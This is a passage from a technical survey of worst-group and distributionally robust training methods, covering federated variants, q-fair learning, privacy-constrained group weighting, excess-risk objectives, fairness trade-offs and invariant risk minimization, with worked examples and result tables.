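For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that DRFA's error is of order 1/T^(3/8) after T local steps, with on the order of T^(3/4) rounds. AFL's error is of order 1/√T, with T rounds. DRFA therefore communicates less for the same number of steps, but it needs more steps to reach the same error. An error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−8/3) steps and therefore 1/ε² rounds, the same order as AFL. If τ is a constant, DRFA has AFL's rate, so in theory it saves at most a constant factor in rounds.

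That factor can still be useful. In an experiment with ten clients, each holding one category of Fashion-MNIST, DRFA with ten local steps per round reached 50% accuracy on the worst client in fewer rounds and less time than AFL. Ordinary federated averaging did not reach 50% in 300 rounds, though its average accuracy was about the same as DRFA's. But results from ten simulated clients are weak evidence of how DRFA would perform on thousands of phones. With 10,000 clients and m = 50, the server would multiply each reported loss by 200, and the weight updates would be much noisier.

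### Reducing the number of rounds

Another drawback of local steps is that they pull each client's model toward that client's own optimum. Suppose two clients have losses x² and 3(x − 1)². The average loss is lowest at x = 0.75. If both clients train to convergence before the server averages their models, they reach 0 and 1, and the averaged model is x = 0.5.

Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that local training with a constant step size also generally misses the optimum in minimax problems, even without gradient noise. Their remedy, gradient tracking, needs an extra exchange at the start of each round to compute the average gradient over all clients. During local training, each client adds to its local gradient the difference between the average gradient and its own at the starting point. In the example,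 the average gradient at 0.75 is zero, so the corrected steps leave both clients there.

Gradient tracking needs only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, but the proof requires full gradients from every client and an objective that is strongly concave in the maximizing variables. AFL's objective is linear in the weights λ, so the theorem does not cover it unless a penalty on the weights is added.

A maximum over clients is also hard to optimize with noisy gradients. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) describes how, when several clients have nearly the same highest loss, small random changes determine whose gradient the algorithm follows. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo and Yang (2024) replace the maximum with two less extreme objectives that do not need a vector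 of client weights.

One is the average of the K highest client losses, as in Zhang and colleagues' variant for outlier groups. Guo and Yang obtain it by minimizing

(1/N) Σ_i max(L_i − s, 0) + (K/N) s

over both the model and a threshold s. With losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and K = 2, the best s is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. At s = 0.3 the expression equals 0.35, which is K/N times 0.7, the average of the two highest losses. Each client keeps a running estimate of its own loss and updates the model only when this estimate exceeds s. It sends the server its model and its value of s, and the server averages both.

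The other objective uses a KL penalty of strength α, so each client's weight is again proportional to exp(loss/α). To compute its weight, a client needs only its own loss and the average of exp(loss/α) over all clients. Clients estimate this average locally and send their estimates to the server, along with the model and a running average of the gradient. Another version uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

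For neural networks, the guarantees concern approximately stationary points, where the gradient is no larger than ε. Guo and Yang's bounds are of order 1/ε⁴ rounds for the top-K objective and 1/ε³ for the KL version, compared with 1/ε¹² for DRFA. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 gives 10,000 rounds for top-K, 1,000 for KL and a trillion for DRFA.

They tested the methods with between 3 and 17 clients on several datasets, including the Pile, a collection of text from 17 kinds of source. FedAdam is a version of federated averaging in which the server uses Adam.

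| Method | CivilComments, worst group / average accuracy | Pile, worst / average log-perplexity | Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 64.2% / 76.4% | 8.09 / 6.79 | 87.2% |
| FedAdam | 65.7% / 76.6% | 7.24 / 6.48 | 94.9% |
| DRFA | 63.3% / 74.1% | 8.01 / 6.70 | 83.0% |
| Top-K losses | 66.9% / 75.7% | 8.15 / 6.91 | 86.7% |
| KL penalty | 69.2% / 77.3% | 7.93 / 6.66 | 92.4% |
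| KL penalty with Adam | 66.3% / 76.1% | 3.61 / 2.65 | 94.0% |

The best evidence for worst-client weighting comes from CivilComments, where the KL version gains five points on the worst group without lowering average accuracy. The large improvement on the Pile must come mostly from Adam, since the same KL penalty without Adam barely beats federated averaging. FedAdam, which minimizes the average loss, performs best on Camelyon17. DRFA does worse than federated averaging on both CivilComments and Camelyon17.

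### q-fair federated learning

Li and colleagues do without explicit client weights. Their objective, q-FFL, raises each client's training loss L_k to a power:

min over θ of Σ_k p_k L_k(θ)^(q+1) / (q + 1),

where p_k is usually the client's share of the data and q ≥ 0. The gradient weights client k by p_k L_k^q. Two equally large clients with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 get relative weights of (0.5, 0.5) for q = 0, (0.17, 0.83) for q = 1 and (0.0003, 0.9997) for q = 5. Setting q = 0 therefore gives the ordinary average, and as q grows the objective approaches AFL's.

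A client can compute L_k^q without knowing any other client's loss, so the server does not need to store old reports. In q-FedAvg, each client trains locally, multiplies its model update by L_k^q and sends the result to the server with one number. The server adds up the updates and divides by the sum of these numbers, which adjusts the step size to the chosen q. Using local steps is a heuristic.

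Li and colleagues compared q = 0 with a tuned value of q on four federated datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | q | Worst 10% of devices, q = 0 / tuned q | All test data, q = 0 / tuned q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 80.8 / 79.0 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 43.0 / 69.9 | 87.3 / 87.7 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 1 | 15.9 / 23.0 | 65.1 / 66.5 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 0.001 | 39.7 / 42.1 | 51.1 / 52.1 |

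Accuracy on the worst devices improves in every case, while overall accuracy drops little or not at all. But the best value of q varies by a factor of 5,000 across problems, so users have to tune it for each one.

To compare with AFL, Li and colleagues used the Adult and Fashion-MNIST tasks from Mohri and colleagues and let every client take part in each round.

| Objective | Adult, doctorate holders / all | Fashion-MNIST, shirts / all |
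|---|---|---|
| Average loss (q = 0) | 69.9 / 83.2 | 66.0 / 78.8 |
| AFL | 73.0 / 82.5 | 71.4 / 77.8 |
| q-FFL, smaller q | 74.1 / 82.6 | 74.2 / 77.8 |
| q-FFL, larger q | 74.4 / 82.3 | 74.7 / 77.1 |

With a suitable q, q-FFL did better than AFL even on the worst domain, which is the one AFL optimizes for. On Adult, the group is so small that the narrow lead doesn't mean much. On Fashion-MNIST, AFL's accuracy on shirts varied by 4.2 points between runs and q-FFL's by less than one, which suggests that AFL's objective is harder to optimize. Li and colleagues suspect that the kinks in the maximum also explain why AFL needed more rounds.

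### Unknown participation and shifts within clients

AFL assumes that the server can reach every client and choose its weight. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FedeRage*, study a server that averages whatever models arrive and has no information about how likely each client is to take part. They show that this minimizes an average that weights each client in proportion to how often it participates. They call such a server "agnostic", while in AFL the word refers to the unknown test mixture.

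FedeRage replaces part or all of the average loss with the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction a of the losses. This can multiply a client's weight by at most 1/a. In one example, three clients participate with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so each rare client has 5% of the weight. With a = 0.1, that can rise to 50%, but a client that never participates still has zero weight. Each client stores only one additional number. For convex losses, the error bound after T rounds shrinks as 1/√T, but using only the worst tenth of the losses makes it ten times as large, so the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds.

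The methods so far also treat each client's small dataset as if it were the client's true distribution. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* extends DRFA with a Wasserstein ball around each client's data. Before each training step, the client shifts its example to increase the loss, with a penalty on how far the example moves. The convergence rate is again of order 1/T^(3/8), plus an error from finding these shifts only approximately. If every client's true distribution lies in its ball, the robust training loss is an upper bound on the risk for any mixture of clients. The experiments simulate six clients that predict market demand.

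### Wrong labels and false reports

Worst-client training gives more weight to clients with a high loss, whatever the reason. In Mohri and colleagues' two-client example, one client had random labels, so its loss stayed high and it determined the whole model.

*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on medical scans in which some clients had rare kinds of data and others had wrong labels. A method designed to help the worst clients gave more weight to both groups, and it did worse than ordinary federated averaging when wrong labels were present. Adding a standard defense against bad data lowered the weight of both groups.

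Clients with corrupted data and honest clients with difficult data both have a high loss, so protecting the model from the first group conflicts with training it to serve the second. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) gives high-loss clients less weight, the opposite of AFL. The paper's stated limitations include unfairness to honest clients with difficult data and the technical difficulty of distinguishing corrupted data from data that are just different.

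Clients can also lie about their losses. In worst-client training, a dishonest client gains influence by reporting a high loss. A defense that favors low losses lets it do the same by reporting a very low one. Grouping phones into domains dilutes each report, but an arbitrarily large false loss can still dominate a domain's average. Secure aggregation makes false reports harder to detect because it hides individual reports from the server.

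Researchers have proposed several kinds of defense:

- **Limits on the weights.** Deng and colleagues suggest a penalty on λ to blunt very large false reports. Guo and Yang recommend the KL version over the top-K one when outliers or malicious clients are a concern. Such limits reduce the damage but also the protection for clients with rare data.
- **A second measurement.** Wu and colleagues also measure how clearly the model's internal features separate into clusters, which requires no labels. Poor separation and a high loss suggest rare or difficult data. Good separation and a high loss suggest wrong labels, because the model seems able to handle the inputs. The server then excludes these clients' data or keeps only examples that the model classifies confidently.
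- **Comparison with other clients.** This works only while most clients are reliable. In a test with five clients in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026), a median-based method failed when three were unreliable. It gave three clients 31% of the weight each and the other two 4% each.
- **Different treatment of clients and examples.** *FedTilt* (2025) favors clients with high losses but can reduce the influence of high-loss examples within each client. Its demonstration with outliers has only two clients and synthetic data.
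- **Personal models.** *Ditto* (2020) trains a model for each device, so a device does not have to rely on a global model that others may have corrupted.

### Privacy limits on small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the result. With a privacy parameter of ε = 1, replacing an example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, plus a small allowance δ. The usual private training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum.

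Worst-group training gives more weight to the gradients of a small, difficult group, and clipping can undo much of this. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. Equal group weights multiply the gradient of each of these 56 images by 0.25 × 4,795/56, or about 21, and that of a landbird on land by about 0.34. If both gradients have length 0.5, their weighted lengths are 10.7 and 0.17. Clipping them at length 1 reduces the ratio between them from 62 to about 6.

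Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore change how often training uses each group. Their algorithm, ASC (adaptively sampled and clipped), divides each batch among the groups in proportion to their weights. Sampling a small group often weakens its members' privacy, because each of them appears in more batches. ASC compensates by clipping gradients more strictly in groups with a high sampling rate, so that each step has the same privacy loss for every group. It adds noise once, to the sum of all the gradients. Every few steps, it updates the group weights with GroupDRO's exponential rule, using clipped and noisy losses.

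They compared ASC with DP-SGD, with reweighted losses under ordinary clipping, and with two versions of an earlier method by Zhou and Bassily that draws each batch from a single group. The table gives worst-group accuracy and the average of the group accuracies, in percent, for ε = 1. For the earlier method, it shows the version with the higher worst-group accuracy.

| Method | MNIST with one rare digit | CelebA | Bank fraud |
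|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4 / 84.8 | 16.7 / 67.8 | 0.9 / 50.0 |
| Reweighted losses | 62.8 / 74.7 | 28.3 / 72.5 | 44.9 / 56.2 |
| Zhou and Bassily | 7.5 / 22.0 | 34.0 / 64.2 | 39.9 / 53.7 |
| ASC | 75.2 / 86.3 | 64.4 / 75.9 | 46.3 / 57.8 |

ASC has the best score in every column and leads by 30 points on CelebA. The CelebA task here is to predict gender, so these figures are not comparable with those for hair color. On bank fraud, ASC's lead over reweighted losses is within the variation between runs, and every method scores below 50% on its worst group, which is worse than a coin flip.

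Stricter clipping limits how much ASC can help very small groups. In long training runs, the most a group can contribute to a step is proportional to its size, however often the algorithm samples it, so larger groups can outweigh a small one. The privacy guarantee protects an example's features and label, but not its group membership. ASC has to draw examples from each group on demand, so using it on phones would require a way to recruit more phones from a difficult group without revealing which phones belong to it.

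## What worst-case accuracy costs on average

Training for the worst group lowers average accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Agnostic federated learning lowered overall accuracy on Adult by two points, while GroupDRO without extra regularization raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points and did not lower the average. The effect on average accuracy depends on how the groups differ, how flexible the model is and how much data each group has.

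### When a trade-off has to arise

There is no trade-off if one model has the lowest risk on every group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out when this happens, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under cross-entropy loss, the model that minimizes a weighted sum of the group risks predicts a weighted average of the groups' label probabilities at each input. A group counts for more in this average if its weight is larger or the input is more common in it. Each group's risk is then its lowest possible risk plus the average KL divergence between its own label probabilities and the prediction.

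That second part is zero for every group if the label probabilities for a given input are the same in all groups. It is also zero if the input reveals the example's group, because the model can then treat the groups differently. Waterbirds should meet the first condition, since a clear picture of a gull shows a waterbird on any background.

Groups conflict when the same input requires different predictions for different groups. In Mohri and colleagues' two-client example, the only input always has label 1 for one client but has it half the time for the other. More data cannot resolve this conflict, but giving the model the client's identity would. The model could then assign label 1 a probability of 100% for the first client and 50% for the second.

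Training must also trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another when the model is too simple to fit all the groups at once. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show this with a linear classifier and two groups whose classes have different boundaries. Ordinary training classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while minimizing the worst group's risk gives 83% and 82%. The average they report, which counts both groups equally, rises from 77.5% to 82.5%. But if the majority makes up 90% of the data, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 83%. The two methods have the same overall accuracy when the majority's share is 63%.

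With limited data, a trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy can arise even if one model would be best for every group. Putting large weights on a few examples makes the model fit their noise, which worsens its predictions for other groups too. But a model that has memorized the training examples from small groups is less accurate on new examples from those groups than it could be, so better training can help them without hurting other groups.

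### The Pareto frontier of group risks

A model is *Pareto efficient* if every model that does better on some group does worse on another. The group risks of all the efficient models form the *Pareto frontier*. With two groups, one can draw it as a curve, with one group's risk on each axis. Along the curve, lowering one risk raises the other.

With unlimited data, ERM gives the point on this frontier where the weights equal the groups' shares of the data. Other positive weights give other points. Martinez and colleagues show that if the risks and the set of models are convex, every efficient model minimizes the weighted risk for some choice of weights.

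If the frontier crosses the line of equal risks, GroupDRO's solution is at the crossing. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose an efficient model has a risk of 0.3 on every group. A model with a lower worst-group risk would have a risk below 0.3 on every group, so the first model would not be efficient. If the frontier never crosses the line, the same group has the higher risk at every point on the frontier. GroupDRO's solution is then at the end where that group's risk is lowest, however high the other group's risk is there.

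A model trained on a finite sample usually falls short of the best possible trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. This is why both sometimes improve in real experiments.

### When the worst group is only noisy

Suppose a model has to predict a number and can only give the same answer, θ, for everyone. Group A has 90% of the data, and its labels have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In group B, every label is 1. Under squared loss, the risks are

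R_A(θ) = θ² + 1 and R_B(θ) = (θ − 1)².

The 1 in group A's risk is noise that no choice of θ can remove. The efficient models are those with θ between 0 and 1. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises A's risk from 1 to 2 and lowers B's from 1 to 0.

If B has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, the weighted risk is lowest at θ = w. ERM weights each group by its share of the data, so it gives θ = 0.1, where A's risk is 1.01 and B's is 0.81.

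GroupDRO minimizes the higher of the two groups' risks. Since R_A − R_B = 2θ, A has the higher risk whenever θ is positive, and lowering θ reduces that risk until θ = 0, where both risks are 1. Below zero, B's risk rises above 1, so θ = 0 is the minimax solution. At this solution, GroupDRO gives all the weight to A, which already had 90% of the data.

| Objective | θ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Excess risk on A | Excess risk on B | Average risk |
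|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest excess risk | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

Compared with ordinary training, GroupDRO lowers group A's risk by 0.01 but raises the risk of group B, the minority, by 0.19, even though the method is meant to protect minority groups.

The result depends on how noisy A is. If A's noise is lowered from 1 to c, GroupDRO gives θ = (1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5, θ is 0.25 and B's risk is 0.56, compared with 0.81 under ERM. GroupDRO is worse than ERM for B only when c is above 0.8, so some difference in noise between groups is harmless, but a large one can reverse the method's effect.

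*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the damage is greater. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model may predict either 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.6 has the lower worst-case squared loss, 0.26 against 0.29, so distributionally robust training selects it. Compared with predicting 0.3, this lowers the loss on the second distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the first by 0.21.

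Poor data collection, for example with bad cameras, can make a group's data noisy. Słowik and Bottou warn that worst-group training may then improve performance on this group slightly while lowering performance on all the others to about the same level.

### Subtracting the lowest achievable risk

One reply is to judge a model on each group by how far it falls short of what is possible there. If R_g* is the lowest risk that any available model reaches on group g, the objective becomes

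min over θ of max over g of [ R_g(θ) − R_g* ].

A group's *excess risk*, which Agarwal and Zhang call regret, is its risk minus the lowest risk achievable for that group. In the worked example, the lowest risks are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the excess risks are θ² and (θ − 1)². The larger of the two is smallest at θ = 0.5, where both are 0.25. Group B's risk falls sharply, to 0.25, but this solution has the highest average risk of the three, at 1.15.

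The same change also alters the result in Mohri and colleagues' two-client example. Minimizing the largest excess risk gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, and each client then has an excess risk of 0.22. Pooled training gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, and minimizing the plain agnostic loss gives it 0.5.

The lowest risk is unknown, and the proposed methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. A simple substitute is a fixed baseline for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues describe earlier work that uses the variance of the labels as this baseline, so that training maximizes the smallest amount of variance explained in any environment. This baseline is exactly right in the worked example, but the variance of the labels is the risk of the best constant prediction, which can be far from the risk of the best model. For example, if the labels have a variance of 4 in two environments,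 but the inputs determine the label in one and are useless in the other, both baselines are 4 and the environment with useless inputs still dominates.

Słowik and Bottou recommend training the chosen kind of model separately on each group and using the resulting risks as the baselines. They also prove that one can justify almost any result by choosing the baselines to fit it, because a model that minimizes some weighted average of the group risks is also, at least locally, a minimax solution if the baselines equal its own risks. With baselines of 1.01 for A and 0.81 for B, the minimax solution to the worked example is θ = 0.1, the ERM model. Choosing the baselines therefore means deciding which differences between groups are acceptable.

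Agarwal and Zhang estimate the lowest risk by refitting the model on every allowed reweighting of the training data. Their algorithm then alternates between fitting the main model to the current mixture and raising the weights of the distributions where that model's regret is high. Each step requires a full training run, which is impractical with large datasets.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* by training one additional model per group alongside the main one. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from every group and updates that group's own model on it. It also subtracts the group model's loss on the example from the main model's loss, and this difference replaces the loss in GroupDRO's exponential weight update. Early in training, the groups' own models are still poor, so the excess risks are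 underestimated. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough to keep the convergence rate nearly optimal for convex losses. The method takes more computation because it trains an extra model for each group, so four groups require five models.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, apply GroupDRO to excess loss in medicine. Each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. A group with few informative tests has a high loss under any model, so plain GroupDRO would concentrate on patients whose predictions it cannot improve. For each group, they estimate the lowest loss in three steps:

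1. Set aside part of the group's data, and use cross-validation on the rest to choose among several kinds of model.
2. Train the chosen model on the rest and measure its loss on the part set aside. Repeat this for each part and average the losses.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error, without letting the estimate fall below zero.

Without the margin, an estimate that was too high by chance would hide some of the group's excess loss and lower its weight. The margin is larger for small groups, so it gives them more weight, as Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment does. An error that is the same for all groups has no effect because it shifts every excess loss equally. Konti and colleagues report reductions of up to 79% in worst-group loss and up to 95% in excess loss. Their method also changes the network so that groups can share what they learn, so the objective alone may account for only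 part of these reductions.

Excess risk has a weakness of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models:

| Model | Risk on distribution 1 | Risk on distribution 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest regret selects f₂, although f₃ is almost as good on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2. This happens because regret on distribution 1 is measured against f₁, whose perfect performance there no acceptable model can match, even though f₁ is useless on distribution 2. GroupDRO selects f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang concede is arguably the right choice. Excess risk is the better measure when groups differ in noise, but raw risk can be better when a group's lowest risk comes from a model that nobody would use for the other groups.

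### Who pays in practice

A small drop in average accuracy can mean many more mistakes for people outside the worst group. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA runs with a strong ℓ2 penalty, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 49 points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training set. If they were ERM's worst group, then among 10,000 people with the same group proportions, GroupDRO would correctly classify at least 40 more blond men and at least 270 fewer other people.

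Whether this trade-off is bad depends on where the model will be used. If accuracy within each group and the relative proportions of the other groups stayed the same, GroupDRO would be more accurate overall in any population with more than about 5% blond men.

These averages do not show which of the other groups lose accuracy. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) track each group's error while training linear models to predict violent crime rates in US communities, which they classify by their largest racial group. Under ordinary training, the mean squared error was highest for Black communities and lowest, at 0.005, for white ones. Minimax training reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02, but it raised the error for white communities to slightly below that level and also increased the overall error. All these errors are on the training data.

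### Between the average and the maximum

If the full minimax solution lowers average accuracy too much, a designer can use an objective between the average loss and the maximum loss. One option is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which FedeRage applies to federated clients. CVaR is the average of the highest losses, where a is the fraction of losses included. Suppose eight examples each have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. With a = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, 0.48. With a = 0.2, it is the average of the two highest losses, 2. With a = 0.1, it is the maximum, 3.

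Applied to individual examples, CVaR needs no group labels, and it is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction a of the data. For the bound to cover the 56 waterbirds on land, a must be at most 0.012. CVaR then has the same drawback as a large KL ball, because the images with the highest losses may not be those waterbirds. Applied to groups, CVaR is the average of the highest group risks. Guo and Yang use this version for federated clients.

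Tilted losses, the subject of *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), replace the average with

(1/t) log( average of exp(t × loss) ).

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero and the maximum as t grows. For losses of 0.2 and 1.0, it is 0.60 near t = 0, 0.68 at t = 1 and 0.93 at t = 10. Its gradient weights each loss in proportion to exp(t × loss), so tilting group losses with equal starting weights is the same as GroupDRO with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. The q-fair objective for federated learning is similar but uses a power instead of an exponential. A negative t gives less weight to high losses, which can help when they come from wrong labels.

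Neither approach solves the noisy-group problem, because both still give more weight to high losses. In the worked example, tilting the group risks gives A more weight than its 90% share for every positive t. At t = 1, θ falls from 0.10 to 0.086, so B is already worse off than under ERM. Tilting the excess risks instead would avoid this.

A third approach, from Diana and colleagues, minimizes average error subject to the condition that no group's error exceeds a cap γ. Each group's weight starts at its share of the data, rises while the group's error is above the cap, and falls back toward that share while the error is below it. Repeating training with different caps traces the trade-off between average and worst-group error.

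They also cap false positives on COMPAS, a dataset of arrests from one Florida county, where a false positive means wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error has a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping this rate at 5% gives an overall error of 39%, and lowering the cap to zero raises the overall error to 44%. These figures come from the training data, so the trade-off for new defendants may differ.

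The weights don't have to be exactly right to capture most of the benefit. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealized linear classifier for 117,649 combinations of group sizes. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 92.1% when the groups were perfectly balanced, and about 91.8% or more for a tenth of the combinations, including some that were substantially unbalanced. The calculation assumes normally distributed features and does not directly optimize worst-group accuracy, though Pan and colleagues report similar results for it in experiments. These results suggest that someone collecting data can often stop before the groups are equal.

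### Fairness and leveling down

When the groups are made up of people, choosing an objective also means choosing who bears the errors. *Minimax group fairness*, which Martinez and colleagues proposed for classification, and Mohri and colleagues' good-intent fairness both aim to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The argument for this aim is that a good average doesn't help the people a model fails. Słowik and Bottou add that such failures can grow. Voice assistants have trouble with some accents, so people with those accents use them less and supply less training data, and the next model may serve them even worse.

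A common alternative is to require equal error rates. The standard objection, known as *leveling down*, is that a model can meet this requirement by making worse predictions for the better-off groups without helping anyone. Diana and colleagues found this when predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Compared with the minimax model, equalizing the errors raised the error for autumn and winter and didn't lower it for any season. They argue that leveling down is especially hard to defend where most of the people concerned are disadvantaged, as in predicting which children are at risk of abuse, because raising one group's error there takes nothing from the privileged.

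On COMPAS, the minimax model had group errors between 29.5% and about 32.5%, while the equal-error model had errors of 38% to 39% for every group. This gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring equal errors, because deliberately adding mistakes to the minimax model for the better-off groups would bring every group's error to about 32.5%. The increase beyond that comes from the equal-error algorithm and the simple classifier it used.

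Reducing the gap between groups can hurt the worst-off group. Suppose one model gives three groups risks of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and another gives them risks of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.45. The second model reduces the gap between the highest and lowest risk from 0.30 to 0.20, but it raises the highest risk. Martinez and colleagues point out that both models can be Pareto efficient, because the second group has a lower risk under the second model. With only two groups, an efficient model with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group risk.

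As with good-intent fairness, the minimax objective alone does not rule out needless harm to better-off groups. Martinez and colleagues therefore consider only efficient models, and Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the lowest average error. Both rules still allow a large loss for everyone else in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst-off group. Someone who objects to leveling down because it wastes welfare has reason to object to this too. A cap on group error is one way to limit that loss. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between their model and strict equality to policymakers, who may value equal treatment for its own sake.

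There is also disagreement about which group is worst off. In the worked example, A has the higher raw risk, but B has the higher excess risk under ERM. If A's labels are inherently unpredictable, helping B makes sense. But if A's risk is high because its members had worse cameras or fewer medical tests, subtracting that risk treats an existing disadvantage as unavoidable. Słowik and Bottou recommend checking whether each group's lowest achievable risk is acceptable before doing any worst-group training. If it isn't, no choice of weights will help, and that group needs better data or a better model.

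## Invariance penalties: IRM and V-REx

GroupDRO and agnostic federated learning change the weight of each group or client in the training loss. If color predicts the label in every environment, using it lowers the risk on every mixture of those environments, so no choice of weights will make a model ignore it. Invariance penalties discourage the use of such features by adding a term to the loss that is large when the best classifier on the model's features (IRM) or the model's risk (V-REx) differs between environments.

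### What makes a predictor invariant

Think of a model as a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, followed by a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combined predictor w∘Φ *invariant* across a set of environments if the same w has the lowest possible risk on these features in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the average label for a given feature value h,

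E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h],

is the same in every environment e where that value occurs. In Colored MNIST, shape meets the condition, because it is right 75% of the time in both training environments, but color does not.

A predictor can satisfy the invariance condition and still be useless. A representation that discards all information satisfies it whenever the average label is the same in every environment. The condition also doesn't restrict feature values that occur in only one environment, so a representation that reveals which environment each example came from can satisfy it while using spurious features.

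An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, though its distribution may differ. Many domain-adaptation methods instead aim for features whose distribution is the same everywhere. Suppose half the photographs from one country show cows, and 80% of those from another do. A perfect cow detector is invariant, but its output has a different distribution in each country. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in both training environments, but color is not invariant because its relation to the label differs.

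Equal risk across environments neither implies invariance nor follows from it. If two laboratories record the same quantity with error variances of 1 and 4, a model that predicts the true value is invariant, but its squared-error risks are 1 and 4. Conversely, if the risks in two environments are θ² and 4(θ − 1)², they are equal at θ = 2/3, but that model is not invariant because the best θ is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

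### From IRM to IRMv1

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

min over Φ and w of R₁(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ),
subject to w having the lowest risk of any classifier on Φ in each environment.

This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains its own training problem, whose solution depends on Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues make it practical in three steps.

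"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraints with a penalty, the squared norm of the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to w. For a convex loss, this is zero exactly when w is optimal for that environment. The distance between w and the environment's best classifier works less well as a penalty because it can jump. If Φ multiplies a spurious feature by 0.01, the best classifier gives that feature 100 times the weight to compensate. The distance therefore grows as Φ gets close to discarding the feature, then drops suddenly when Φ discards it. The gradient penalty has no such jump.

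"Invariant Risk Minimization" then fixes w. Otherwise, training could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

Finally, they set w to the number 1. For linear models, they prove that this is enough to detect every invariant predictor. The result is IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + β × ( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and β sets the penalty's strength. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment e.

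Suppose a Colored MNIST model uses only color and assigns 85% probability to the label that matches the color, which is the average agreement in training. It is overconfident in the environment where color and label agree 80% of the time and underconfident in the one where they agree 90% of the time. With cross-entropy loss, the derivatives are about 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty is about 0.015β. A model that uses only shape, with a probability of 75%, has no penalty. Its total risk is 0.28 higher than the color model's, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only if β is above about 19.

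During training, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate each squared derivative by multiplying estimates from two separate batches. Squaring a single noisy estimate would add its variance to the penalty, even for an invariant model.

### What the relaxation gives up

IRMv1 tests only the effect of rescaling all of a model's outputs together, so a model can pass without being invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs zero has no penalty, but its high risk usually rules it out. They left open whether some non-invariant predictors would have both low risk and a low penalty.

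*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) answers this with a problem that has two binary features, shape and color. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% at test. The labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the risks with unlimited data and, for IRMv1, an arbitrarily strong penalty.

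| Method | Training, color right 80% | Training, color right 75% | Test, color right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

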